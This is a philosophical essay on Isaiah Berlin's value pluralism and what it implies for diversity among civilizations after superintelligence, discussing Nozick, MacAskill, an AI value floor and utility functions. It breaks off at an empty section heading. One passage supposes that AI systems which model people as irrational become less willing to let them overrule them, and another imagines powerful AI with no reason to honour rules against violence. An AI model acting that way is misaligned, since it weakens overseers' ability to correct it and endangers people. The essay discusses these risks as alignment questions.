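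Crowder and Galston both want diversity, but they count different things. Crowder thinks pluralists should care more about the diversity of values than the diversity of cultures, and should want a variety of values within each group as well as between groups. For example, ten villages might have ten languages and ten religions, but in every village the elders decide whom the young will marry and what work they will do. A single town with one language might have a monastery, a theatre and a thriving trade union. Galston would protect the villages as long as people could leave them, while Crowder might well see more diversity in the town.

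Crowder's way of counting suits the argument from coverage better, because that argument is about how many goods exist somewhere, and ten versions of obedience to elders may amount to only one or two. But his version of liberalism might reduce the number of distinct societies. Crowder also argues that pluralists should accept community as a substantial value but be ready to question traditions, and that personal autonomy has a special role when people must choose between incommensurable goods. He would therefore have the state educate children to think for themselves, even in groups that would prefer otherwise. Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, calls views like this "autonomy liberalism" and Galston's "toleration liberalism", and notes that Gray rejects liberalism altogether. Baltzly warns that basing liberalism on a full theory of the good, as both Crowder and Galston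 do, makes it more tempting to interfere in non-liberal groups. If every civilization had to raise its children to be autonomous, ways of life that depend on people never seriously considering another would disappear.

### A link in people's minds

Crowder admits in *Value Pluralism, Diversity and Liberalism* (2015) that Berlin believed pluralism and liberalism had some affinity but never made clear what it was. The political theorist Alex Zakaras suggested in 2013 that Berlin saw the link as psychological, not logical. On this reading, people who think there is a single final answer about how to live are tempted to impose it, while those who see something worthwhile in several ways of life are less inclined to crush any of them, though they could do so without contradicting themselves.

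Zakaras argued that a pluralist could defend illiberal institutions without contradiction. Such a person could admit that liberty is a real good and regret its loss, but still prefer order. Galston and Crowder replied to his article, but as Zakaras pointed out, neither disputed his reading of Berlin. They wanted to know what pluralists should think, regardless of what Berlin had thought.

If Zakaras is right, the link between pluralism and diversity is an empirical question, and some of the evidence might not favour diversity. Some people who decide that no way of life is best may become more generous to their neighbours, while others may conclude that it doesn't matter which ways of life survive. The link would also be a fact about human beings, so designers might be able to build an AI system that accepted pluralism but still spread one way of life everywhere.

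### Nine societies

An example isolates the step from "each good is real" to "more of them should be realised". Suppose there is room for nine societies of equal size, each fully realising one good. In Future A, all nine are devoted to liberty. In Future B, three are devoted to liberty, three to solidarity and three to contemplation. All the societies are peaceful, and nobody learns from another society, so the argument from discovery does not apply.

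To compare the two futures, we give each good a positive weight, with the three weights adding up to 1. Because pluralists deny that any one set of weights is correct, we rank one future above the other only if it scores higher under *every* such set. The economist Amartya Sen used a similar unanimity rule to compare income distributions when people disagree about how to measure inequality.

The simplest method is to count societies, with each adding the weight of its good to the total. If liberty has weight *w*, Future A is worth 9*w*. Future B is worth three times the sum of all the weights, and since the weights sum to 1, it is always worth 3. Future A is therefore worth more when *w* is above 1/3, and Future B when *w* is below 1/3. Different sets of weights give different rankings, so neither future ranks above the other.

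Future A can still be better even if, as one might object, a ninth free society adds less than the first did. Suppose the value of a good grows with the square root of the number of societies that realise it, so that nine societies are worth only three times as much as one. Future A is then worth 3*w* and Future B is worth √3, or about 1.73, so Future A is now better only when *w* is above about 0.58.

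| Weight of liberty | A, counting | B, counting | A, square root | B, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.73 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.73 |

The two futures are not equally good either. If they were, adding a tenth free society to Future A would make it better than Future B. But when we count societies, the addition only lowers the weight at which A becomes better from 1/3 to 3/10, and B is still better under some sets of weights. The student's choice between law and philosophy follows the same pattern.

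The example also shows what is right in Williams's remark. If Future A has room for a tenth society and it is devoted to contemplation, the world improves on every set of weights. More does mean better when diversity requires giving up nothing else. But a tenth society devoted to *liberty* would also be an improvement on every set of weights, and which addition is better depends on the weights. On the square-root assumption, the new kind has a considerable advantage, because the contemplative society is the better addition if contemplation has more than about a sixth of liberty's weight. Still, contemplation has less than that on some sets of weights.

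So Future B is better only if we add a further premise, such as a cap on how much any single good can weigh. If we simply count societies, even the lowest possible cap, 1/3, produces a tie, because it makes all three weights equal. If we use square roots, a cap of 1/2 is enough, because Future A is then worth at most 1.5. A pluralist might defend such a cap in the spirit of the 1994 reply, by saying that reasonable people who looked closely at these two futures would not give liberty more than half the weight. That may be true, but it is a judgement about liberty, solidarity and contemplation, and it does not follow from the fact that there are many values. Crowder cannot derive equal weights from his claim that no good is superior, because he also says that incommensurable values "cannot be said to be equal according to any measure".

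Another possible premise is that it is especially important for each good to be realised at least once. In the extreme version, a good counts fully once one society realises it, and further societies add nothing. Future A is then worth *w*, which is less than 1, and Future B is worth 1, so B is worth more on every set of weights. In a milder version, all nine societies count, but each good that exists somewhere adds a bonus. With a bonus of 3 per good, Future A is worth 9*w* + 3 and Future B is worth 12, so B is again worth more on every set of weights. With a smaller bonus, A can still be worth more if liberty has enough weight.

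Many people find something like this premise attractive, and this kind of reasoning leads them to care more about the last speakers of a language than about the same number of English speakers. But it is easier to accept for things like paintings, where a ninth copy adds little to the first, than for societies. People in a ninth free society enjoy their freedom as much as people in the first, and freedom elsewhere would not make up for losing their own.

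Someone can accept the premise without wanting nine societies with one value each. If every society gave a third of its life to each good, counting would again give a total of 3, as in Future B. Whether it is better to mix the goods everywhere or keep them apart depends on how much they weaken when combined.

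## The man who pushes pins into people: which value systems does pluralism exclude?

In *Rationality of Value Judgments* (1964), a three-page essay, Berlin imagines meeting a man who pushes pins into people. Asked why, the man says he enjoys the feeling of a pin going into something springy, and that a tennis ball would do equally well. He has no grudge against his victims and takes no pleasure in their pain. He knows that people feel pain and tennis balls don't, but he can't see why that matters.

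Berlin thought we would not understand this man well enough to call him wicked, as most people would. A sadist wants his victims to suffer, and a torturer may want information, so both see that pain matters to the person who feels it. The pin-pusher doesn't treat pain as a reason for or against anything. In his 1982 letter to Parekh, Berlin contrasted cases like this with the belief that the earth is flat, which is mistaken but perfectly intelligible. A person who denies certain value judgements seems "not just eccentric or wrong, but mad".

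Anyone who wants the world to contain more kinds of value needs to decide whether such people's ends count as values. Most of us recognise liberty, solidarity and contemplation as good ends. If every end counted as a value, a society of people who push pins into others would add as much to the world's diversity as a society of monks.

Nobody can understand how the pin-pusher can know about the pain and give it no weight. His pleasure is easier to understand, since plenty of people enjoy popping bubble wrap. In another letter, Berlin considers a man who collects large paintings but not small ones, though he doesn't find the large ones more attractive and can give no reason for his choice. Berlin thought this collector irrational, but would still know how to talk to him and live with him.

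Psychiatrists describe real people who come close to this, and can sometimes predict what they will do. Berlin thought nobody could empathise with a psychopath, but admitted that he might be wrong and that some people claimed they could. So by "unintelligible" he meant that he could not imagine himself, in any circumstances, wanting what such a person wants while remaining recognisably human, not that such a person was impossible to explain. The verdict therefore depends partly on how much the person judging can imagine.

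### The human horizon

Berlin thought that human nature limits what people can pursue as an end in itself. In a late essay, excerpted in the blog post *Berlin on Pluralism* (Shunya's Notes), he says that the number of human values is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26". Berlin can understand why another man pursues one of these values even if Berlin does not, and what might lead Berlin to pursue it too. He called this limit the human horizon. It encloses every end that people can understand as worth pursuing, including many that a particular person would reject.

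Berlin gave no real argument that the number of human values is finite, and a limit on what those values can be does not imply that it is. There are infinitely many shades between white and black, but none of them is red. Berlin needed only the claim that other people can grasp every human value through imagination. He also gave no formula for where the horizon lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his view of human nature to the way we recognise faces. Human faces vary enormously, but we can tell them from other faces without being able to define the difference.

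The horizon was Berlin's main answer to critics who called his pluralism relativism. He described a relativist as someone who says that you like your coffee black and I like mine white, that neither of us can understand the other's taste, and that there is nothing more to discuss. The relativist would say the same about a choice between kindness and concentration camps. A pluralist thinks people can understand one another's ends, argue about them and sometimes condemn them.

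A revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to this example because people who take milk in their coffee easily understand people who don't. Perhaps Berlin had in mind a more demanding kind of understanding, in which we feel some pull from the other person's value. The entry's example is the painter Gauguin, who left his family to pursue his art. Someone who would never do that may still feel the pull of art. This reading works well for artists and monks, but it makes Berlin's view of the Nazis harder to accept, since he thought people could understand them and few of us feel any pull towards Nazism.

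In 1992 Berlin told his editor, Henry Hardy, that he rejected relativism because people can empathise with the values of other cultures and because nearly all cultures share a moral core. He added that this empathy depends on the shared core.

Crowder argued in 2025 that the shared core creates a problem for anyone who applies pluralism to whole cultures. He thinks that if all cultures share some values, they are to that extent commensurable, and that people who say whole cultures cannot be ranked have slipped into relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* gives a good answer, which is that cultures can share values and still have no overall ranking. Two civilizations might both value mercy and order but balance them differently, and we could compare how merciful they were without being able to say which was better overall.

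### The Nazis

The Nazis and their local helpers murdered several of Berlin's relatives in Riga in 1941. Yet he insisted for years that the Nazis were not mad. They believed that some people were subhuman and that Jews were poisoning German society. These beliefs were grotesquely false, but anyone can understand wanting to protect a country from poisoners, and can see how someone who held them might commit horrors. The pin-pusher, by contrast, has no false belief to correct.

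This also helps with the problem about feeling a pull, because although few of us are drawn to Nazism as a whole, most of us know what it is to be loyal to a country or afraid for it. But false beliefs do not explain every atrocity. When Hardy pointed out in 1993 that some people do evil because it is evil, Berlin agreed. Berlin also wavered about Hitler, writing to Parekh that if Hitler had broken the basic code that makes society possible, then Berlin literally could not empathise with him.

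Berlin didn't think understanding people was a reason to tolerate what they did. He thought we could understand that Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, had people killed to save souls, and still call the killings wholly evil. He would have gone to war against the Nazis without compunction.

Berlin relied on a minimum of common morality to condemn people whose ends he understood. In 1991 he described this minimum as the values that most societies have shared through most of history. He did not present these values as eternal or provable, but he called them the nearest thing to natural law that an empiricist could accept. He thought anyone was entitled to enforce them, even against a religion or tradition, and that the British had been right to suppress the burning of widows in India. He was therefore more willing to intervene than Mill was over Utah.

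The number of people who accept a practice is a poor guide to whether it violates the moral minimum. Berlin considered slavery a clear violation, yet many people in many places accepted it for most of recorded history. He gave a better reason for excluding it in a 1996 letter to the political theorist Michael Walzer, where he argued that slavery treats people as something close to objects and that everyone has a natural wish to resist this. That reason depends on what slaves want, so it would hold even if every slave-owner had approved of slavery.

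### One limit or two?

Berlin contradicted himself about how the horizon and the minimum are related. In March 1993 he told Hardy that they were two aspects of the same thing. In July he said that they were not the same, because the horizon is "entirely to do with intelligibility", while the core consists of central human values that he was prepared to fight for. Hardy notes that the March answer was neither Berlin's usual view nor, in Hardy's opinion, the better one. The older Stanford encyclopedia entry said that the horizon limits what is morally permissible, but the revised entry describes a boundary around conduct that people can comprehend, whether or not they accept it.

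The July answer must be right if Berlin was right about the Nazis. With only one limit, he would have had to call them either unintelligible or acceptable, and he thought they were neither. If there are two limits, there are four kinds of case:

| | Respects the moral minimum | Violates the moral minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **People can understand the end** | A monk devoted to contemplation | The Nazis |
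| **Nobody can understand the end** | A man who worships wood only because it is wood | The pin-pusher |

Berlin also gives the example of a man who worships wood. The man does not think that a god lives in the wood or that it will bring him luck, and he harms nobody. Berlin put him outside the horizon, but said little about how to treat people like him.

Neither limit follows from value pluralism, which is the view that there are many ultimate values, whatever they are. A pluralist could count the worship of wood among them. The horizon comes from Berlin's view that a value has to be something human beings could choose, and the minimum comes from his view of what people need to live together. A monist could accept both limits. A utilitarian, for instance, could agree that nobody understands the pin-pusher and condemn the Nazis for the misery they caused.

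People who defend diversity by appealing to pluralism therefore cannot rely on it to exclude any value system. To exclude Nazism, they have to defend a moral minimum separately.

### Minds that no human can understand

Human descendants or AI systems might one day pursue ends that make no sense to us. For example, a civilization of artificial minds might spend centuries nudging asteroids from one orbit into another, harming nobody. If people asked why, the minds would answer patiently and at length, and each sentence would be clear, but no human would see the point.

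A civilization could fall within the horizon even if we couldn't follow the details of its pursuits. Most of us cannot follow advanced mathematics, but we know what it is to want to solve a problem. Berlin said he was incapable of composing music, yet he recognised it as worth doing. Beings with artificial bodies could qualify too, at least on Berlin's usual test, which was whether he could communicate with a being and see the point of its ends. A civilization of machines that cared about justice might well pass. The asteroid-movers fail because we can't see why anyone would want what they want.

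One answer is that such a civilization falls outside the horizon, so pluralism gives no reason to preserve it. Berlin told Parekh that creatures whose only aim was to destroy everything blue, with no belief or pleasure behind it, would not be "human for me". He said he could not empathise with the values of lunatics or of "inhabitants of other worlds". He also thought the worth of diversity depended on contact between cultures. In 1991 he wrote that a single universal culture would be terrible, but that if the world consisted of cultures that could not communicate, "nothing would matter at all".

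That last remark is surely an exaggeration, since people in an isolated culture would still matter to one another. Having no pluralist reason to preserve the asteroid-movers would not entitle anyone to destroy them. If they can suffer, that is a reason to leave them alone, just as we protect animals' lives without knowing whether they have ideals.

On another view, the horizon widens as new minds appear that can understand new ends. Some of what Berlin wrote supports this. In his lecture *Isaiah Berlin's Inner Citadel* (2008), Hardy emphasises that Berlin thought nothing about human beings was guaranteed to last, including human nature and the basic categories of our thought. Berlin also believed that new values had appeared in the past. For example, he doubted that anyone had prized sincerity much before the end of the seventeenth century. In 1992 he told the political theorist Harry Jaffa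 that even the most widely shared values could in principle change, and that we could not now anticipate what the new ones would be.

But if an end counts as a value whenever some mind can understand it, the horizon excludes nothing, since a million pin-pushers might understand one another very well. To avoid this, we must require some connection between the new minds and us. Berlin suggested one in his letters. Culture A may resemble B, B may resemble C, and so on, until we reach a culture that has nothing in common with A. He thought such a series would still allow some communication.

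Suppose a civilization starts with 100 values and each generation replaces a tenth of them at random. Parents and children would share 90, and would understand each other about as well as parents and children usually do. But fewer than half of the original values would remain after seven generations, and probably one or none after fifty. Whether the fiftieth generation is inside the horizon depends on whether a link to us through the other forty-nine is enough. Berlin wrote that two cultures with nothing in common could not belong to the same human race, and told Hardy he was "not sure what follows".

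AI designers might also create the fiftieth generation directly, without the forty-nine before it. No one could then come to understand it by working through the generations in between. AI systems that learn from human writing may start much closer to us, but they could drift away later.

The remaining answer is that a value's worth does not depend on whether humans can understand it. Perhaps moving asteroids really is wonderful and we are too limited to see it, as a dog is too limited to see the point of chess. Many philosophers would find this natural, because they think understanding helps us discover what is good but does not make it good. Berlin rejected this answer. He told Parekh that ends are "not independent of human choices". He also said he had no idea what it would be like to believe in a heaven full of values that existed apart from human consciousness, though he vaguely envied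 people who did.

People who disagree with him there can say that the asteroid-movers may be realising a great good. But they will find it hard to tell that civilization from one that is elaborately wasting its time, and they can no longer dismiss the pin-pusher just because nobody understands him. They might still preserve the asteroid-movers in case their way of life turns out to be valuable, but that would be a reason like Mill's, based on our ignorance.

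Berlin's writings favour excluding the asteroid-movers if we have to decide now. But he thought the horizon could change, so our descendants might reach a different verdict. According to Hardy, Berlin did not expect changes that deep in any foreseeable circumstances. Berlin was not, however, considering designers who could make new minds on purpose.

Such designers could also create beings to whom the moral minimum applies less well. Berlin connected this minimum with what his friend, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, called the "minimum content of natural law". Hart argued that every human society needs rules against violence because people can easily hurt one another and nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long. He pointed out that creatures with hard enough shells would need such rules much less. AI systems with many backup copies might also need them less among themselves.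 We would still be easy to hurt, so we would want these systems to follow the rules. But if they were much stronger than us, they would not need our cooperation, and Hart's argument would give them no reason to agree.

### A floor for AI values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a workshop paper on how AI should deal with human disagreement, propose a minimum that developers would train into AI, so it would not depend on the AI needing us. They say developers could already build systems with the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a religious traditionalist or an official in a one-party state, but should not. They propose instead that every system have the same "non-negotiable floor", with room for pluralism above it.

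The floor has one objective, competence, which means solving the user's problem instead of giving an answer the user will like. The system must also be accurate, honest and lawful. It may not trade these constraints away for better results, and it should refuse if it cannot help without breaking one of them. For example, it could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a satisfied customer. It would refuse to help arrange a bribe, even where bribery is common, or to tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie made the treatment work better. Above the floor, systems could adapt to local languages and customs, and to legitimate disagreements about values. A school adviser might aim at high earnings in one place and at social cohesion in another.

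Kazeev and Phan discuss the objection that the floor is itself culturally laden. Part of their case for the floor is that each component has a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Researchers can check whether forecasts come true and whether a system's stated confidence matches the probabilities it has calculated. This is a good reply to the suspicion that "accuracy" just means what Western users believe. But being able to measure something doesn't show that it should take priority, since researchers could also measure how reliably a system tells people to obey their elders.

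The objection is strongest against lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan value rules that apply predictably and impersonally to everyone, though they don't claim that every law is just, and they cite evidence that such rules help large societies prosper. Yet in many places people think that a good man finds a job for his cousin, and that an official who treats his family like strangers is cold. A pluralist would say that loyalty and impartiality are both real values. Kazeev and Phan may be right that AI systems should side with impartiality, but they are ranking one value above another, and people who rank them differently are not making a factual mistake.

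Berlin would probably not have rejected a moral minimum merely because it came from a particular culture, since he never claimed that his own was eternal or that everyone accepted it. By his standard, honesty seems a strong candidate because people in so many times and places have condemned lying, while impersonal law seems a weaker one.

Kazeev and Phan's floor also differs from Berlin's minimum in being mainly about how a system should do its work, rather than what people may do to one another. A competent, accurate, honest and law-abiding assistant could help run a plantation in a country where slavery was legal. Kazeev and Phan say that lawfulness doesn't oblige a system to carry out every lawful request, and that separate safety limits would remain. But those limits would then serve much of the purpose of Berlin's minimum, and people from different cultures would have to agree on them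 too.

Berlin liked to quote the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought civilized people could recognise "the relative validity" of their convictions and still stand for them "unflinchingly". Berlin later told Hardy that "relative" was the wrong word and that he would have said "not eternal or universal". Developers could treat a floor the same way, refusing to let any user bargain it away but letting later generations revise it.

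## Plans for a world after superintelligence: how much diversity do the arguments support?

A minimum moral standard would exclude some value systems, but it wouldn't settle how many of the others should continue. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several arrangements. Anyone designing one has to decide how many civilizations there should be, how separate they should stay and for how long, and who stops one from absorbing the rest. The right answers depend on whether diversity is valued for discovery, individuality, coverage or its own sake.

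### Nozick's framework

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asks whether one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and Ayn Rand, among others. He then asks readers to imagine all these people living in any utopia they have seen described in detail, and to consider whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. He finds it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everybody. His alternative is a framework in which people can found any kind of community, persuade others to join, and leave when they want to, but nobody can impose a vision of the good life on anyone else. A common authority protects these rights, and Nozick identifies it with the minimal state, which does little more than guard people against force, theft and fraud.

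Nozick first tests the idea on imaginary worlds. You create a world and its inhabitants, who can each create a world of their own and move there, and this continues until nobody can imagine a world they would rather live in. Thousand Nations' blog post *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that people in this model can leave or create a world without giving anything up. Real communities need land, and people who leave them lose friends and homes, so a real community might survive even if many of its members would rather be elsewhere.

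Nozick relies partly on the argument from individuality, that people differ too much for one community to suit them all. He also argues that because no community can realise all goods together, communities should offer different mixtures, so that people can choose the one closest to their own balance of values. This second argument resembles Berlin's pluralism, but it differs from the argument from coverage because the mixtures exist for the benefit of the people choosing among them. If nobody wanted to live in a society devoted to contemplation, Nozick's framework would not contain one, and he gives no reason to regret its absence.

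The rest of Nozick's case is about discovery. If one kind of society is best for everyone, people could look for it in two ways. They could use what Nozick calls a design device, which means working out the answer by thinking. He compares this to cavemen trying to think up the best possible society for all time. Or they could use a filter, which starts with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. In his framework, people filter communities by leaving the ones they dislike. Filtering takes less knowledge than designing a society, and because people keep records, they can retry a failed idea when conditions change.

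Nozick insisted that people try out ideas for societies and not just simulate them on a computer, because nobody knows in advance who will have the best ideas, and some good patterns emerge without a plan. A superintelligence might be a far better designer than the cavemen he imagined planning the best society for all time. But Nozick also thought his framework, in which people can form, join and leave communities, was the best way to convince people that a society was the best one, and a design that a machine produced overnight might not convince many.

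Nozick's framework does not guarantee any particular amount of diversity. If everyone freely chose the same kind of community, there would be only one kind. Nozick considers a man who hates sharing property in a world where nearly everyone else wants to live in communes. The man may have to conform, but Nozick thinks the others have not wronged him, because they have no duty to help him live differently.

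It is also unclear how well the framework suits whole civilizations. Nozick lets a small community, but not a state, ban books or forbid its members to opt out of sharing. His main reason is that people in a face-to-face community cannot avoid one another's nonconformity, whereas citizens of a nation can. A civilization of ten billion people is much more like a nation, so by Nozick's reasoning it should let its members live differently without leaving. The framework therefore supports thousands of strict villages better than it supports fifty strict civilizations.

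### Variety until people know better

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) proposes a "morally exploratory world", in which societies try different values and institutions and people can move between them. In Forethought's essay on the society to aim for after superintelligence, MacAskill compares this idea with Nozick's framework and with "Archipelago", a similar proposal from the blogger Scott Alexander. The essay does not mention Mill, but the hope it expresses, that free choice will let the best societies win out, is close to his account of Europe, with migration partly replacing imitation. But migration is an unreliable sign of which societies are best, because people move for money, safety and family, and a society that handed out Berlin's contentment pill might attract millions.

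MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good life is. Forethought's essay adds that this might take little calendar time with superintelligent help. It treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. More exactly, a viatopia is worth at least half as much, in expectation, as a guarantee of one of the best futures people could achieve. MacAskill compares it to educating a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but will want options.

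All these proposals defend variety mainly as a means of discovery, so the variety can be temporary. It may also require little separation between societies. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that many moral points of view could plausibly flourish in a viatopia. However, this could happen within a single society that has lively minorities.

A society that plans to keep its variety only until everyone agrees may have to keep it for ever, because reflection may move people's views further apart. In an essay from the series he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill doubts that people who reflect at length will end up agreeing. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill also model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views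 grows with the square root of time. In that model, a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart.

### A guardian for diversity

*Value Pluralism and AI*, a short 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the world may need a more permanent safeguard, a "Guardian AI" that watches over the diversity of values. It also suggests that international law should require every AI, and every owner of one, to adopt a document explaining the basics of value. According to the post, people need a rich plurality of experiences, and a pluralism of values will promote human well-being. That makes diversity part of a good life or a means to one. The post does not explain how the guardian would work.

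The least intrusive guardian would publish a warning when a way of life was about to disappear, and do nothing more. A stronger one would stop civilizations from conquering or coercing one another, as Nozick's common authority does. The strongest would keep every value system alive, whatever its followers wanted. Suppose a civilization of monks is losing its young people to a neighbour's cities. The strongest guardian would have to stop them from leaving, find recruits or create new monks. Mill's conditions for tolerating Utah rule out stopping them. Creating monks would leave everyone else free, but it means making people in order to preserve a value system.

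A guardian would also need a way to measure diversity. Counting cultures would favour Galston's villages, while counting values might favour Crowder's town. A guardian that put diversity ahead of everything else would be treating one value as overriding, a mistake that Berlin and Williams warned pluralists about. Requiring every AI in the world to adopt the same document is also an odd way to protect diversity.

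### One AI system for many values

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values, have mostly worked on individual systems rather than on the number of civilizations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers. Of these, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, in which a system tries to get the highest score on a single scale, and 82% let people's preferences stand in for their values. The review also describes a recent "pluralist turn" towards systems that accommodate different values. It is hard to say how far the field has turned, because the reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist.

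Papers that cite Berlin draw different lessons from him. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses him to defend judging a system by several conflicting measures of fairness, since each reflects what some group of people means by the word. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Berlin and Williams to argue that real conflicts of value should stay visible. A chatbot that agrees with every user may give very varied answers overall, but its users never meet the disagreement that Mill thought people need to test their opinions.

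*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) cites Berlin's view that some real goods are incompatible, and distinguishes variety in an AI system's answers from a say in how people build and judge the system. A company could let users choose among fifty value systems and still decide alone which fifty to offer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to training systems on average preferences because averaging erases differences between groups, though it grants that developers could combine people's feedback in ways that preserve disagreement. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) claims that aligning a single system fairly with many parties is impossible, but leaves the defence of that claim to another paper. If the claim is right, it is a reason to have several AI systems, but a single civilization could have several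 systems.

Most of this work is about fairness to users who already differ, so it is closest to the argument from individuality. It does little for discovery if everyone consults the same system, because they will share its mistakes.

### Can a utility function represent plural values?

Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the most ambitious use of Berlin. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either ranked or tied. But if some values are incommensurable, some pairs of outcomes are neither. Spizzirri concludes that no consistent utility function can completely represent human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) had made a similar point, calling utility functions approximate representations at best.

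If Berlin is right, the conclusion holds for any single function. But a *set* of functions can represent an incomplete ranking, as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) explains. The rule is:

*x* is at least as good as *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every function *u* in the set.

Where the functions disagree about two outcomes, those outcomes have no ranking, as with the nine societies. Incomplete rankings are a respectable idea in economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory, thought it "very dubious" whether assuming a complete ranking was appropriate.

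Spizzirri considers incomplete rankings but argues that they only postpone the problem, because an AI still has to act. To choose between two unranked options, it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human, which is impractical to do every time.

Picking arbitrarily is less damaging than this suggests. A student who cannot rank law and philosophy can toss a coin without judging either one better or going against her values. She does need to remember her earlier choices, because swaps that each look permissible can together leave her worse off. For example, she might give up a law job with an extra £500 for philosophy, then give up philosophy for the same job without the £500. She can prevent this by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down, and a machine could follow the same rule.

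The number of users creates another problem. If a billion students asked the same system for advice and it always broke ties between law and philosophy in favour of law, the world would run short of philosophers, even though the system had never judged philosophy to be worse. Breaking ties at random would preserve the variety. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), which treats incommensurability as a gap in an agent's preferences, discusses Ruth Chang's proposal that the machine should stop and ask a human. Asking the student would also make the choice her own, and it would be practical because she would answer only for herself. But nobody can answer for everyone about how to divide up a galaxy, so Spizzirri's objection still applies there.

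Developers who train AI on human choices have a further reason to allow for gaps in people's rankings. They commonly show someone two answers and require her to choose one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if she finds the options incomparable, the AI will model her as partly irrational, because she may choose differently another day. An AI that is too sure of what people want has less reason to defer to people it models as irrational. So if developers assume that everyone has a complete ranking, their systems may become less likely to let people overrule them.

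### Who stops one civilization from absorbing the rest?

The arrangements differ a good deal on the practical questions, and some leave them open.

| Arrangement | Main reason | How many civilizations | How separate | For how long | What prevents absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for utopia | Individuality and discovery | As many as people choose, possibly one | Open to anyone who wants to leave | As long as people choose them | A minimal authority, but only against force |
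| Morally exploratory world | Discovery | Several | Open to migrants and ideas | Until the best ways of life win out | Limits on any one society's dominance |
| Long reflection or viatopia | Discovery | No fixed number, possibly one | No separation needed | Until people can choose well | Stable institutions |
| Guardian AI | Human well-being | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently for ever | The guardian |
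| One AI for many values | Individuality | One is enough | No separation needed | As long as people use the system | Nothing in the design |

Banning force would not be enough, because a civilization can also take over by growing. Suppose fifty civilizations start out equal, and one of them grows by 2% a year while the others grow by 1%. After 500 years it will own about 74% of everything, without attacking or persuading anybody. Nozick's authority would have no grounds to intervene. MacAskill's 2022 book suggests international rules against any one country becoming too populous, modeled on the antitrust laws that keep one company from dominating a market.

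Somebody would have to enforce such rules, and an authority strong enough to restrain the largest civilization could also threaten the small ones. Distance might make such an authority less necessary. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled them first might hold them permanently. Fifty civilizations in different parts of space could then survive without an enforcer. But the outcome would depend on how space was first divided. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, a few of them might claim nearly everything before the adherents of most value systems had launched a ship.

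### Would a mixed future waste most of its value?

Even if fifty civilizations could live side by side forever, they might make poor use of what they had. In "No Easy Eutopia", another essay in the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best ones people could feasibly bring about. A future is worth half as much as the best if it is just as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction.

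Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and abundance, on Earth or beyond it, and choose among many groups and cultures. Most people who value diversity would be delighted with it, but its citizens might be making mistakes that none of them noticed. They might own digital minds that deserve to be free, create far too few people or too many, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. They might also be wrong about diversity. If variety matters, a universe of nearly identical lives could lose almost all its value, however happy those lives were.

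One mistake could be enough to lose most of a future's value if that value is a product of several factors instead of a sum. Suppose there are five independent factors, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average value of a future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03 out of a possible 1. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth about 0.034.

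Scale also matters on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views, which hold that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that stayed in our galaxy would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The best use of a galaxy may also be many times better than an ordinary good use. Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine views on which value has an upper limit, and find most of them hard to satisfy too.

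This seems to count heavily against a mixed future. Suppose fifty civilizations share all resources equally. One puts its share to the best possible use, and each of the others achieves 1% as much with its own. Together they achieve 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3% of what was possible.

But suppose nobody knows which of the fifty is right, and everything goes to one chosen at random. That gives a 2% chance of achieving everything and a 98% chance of achieving 1%, which again averages about 3%. So on a linear view, diversity does not lower the expected value while people are completely ignorant, and it avoids staking everything on one guess. Once people can do better than chance, a single civilization has the higher expected value, about 50% if they have an even chance of picking the right one. Much like Mill's argument from discovery, the narrow target therefore supports keeping the alternatives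 going until there are good grounds for choosing among them.

Even someone who was sure of the best use of the reachable universe could leave room for other uses, since fifty civilizations with a galaxy each would occupy only one part in 400 million of it. The objection counts against giving every value system an equal share, but hardly at all against giving each a small one.

### Trade between value systems

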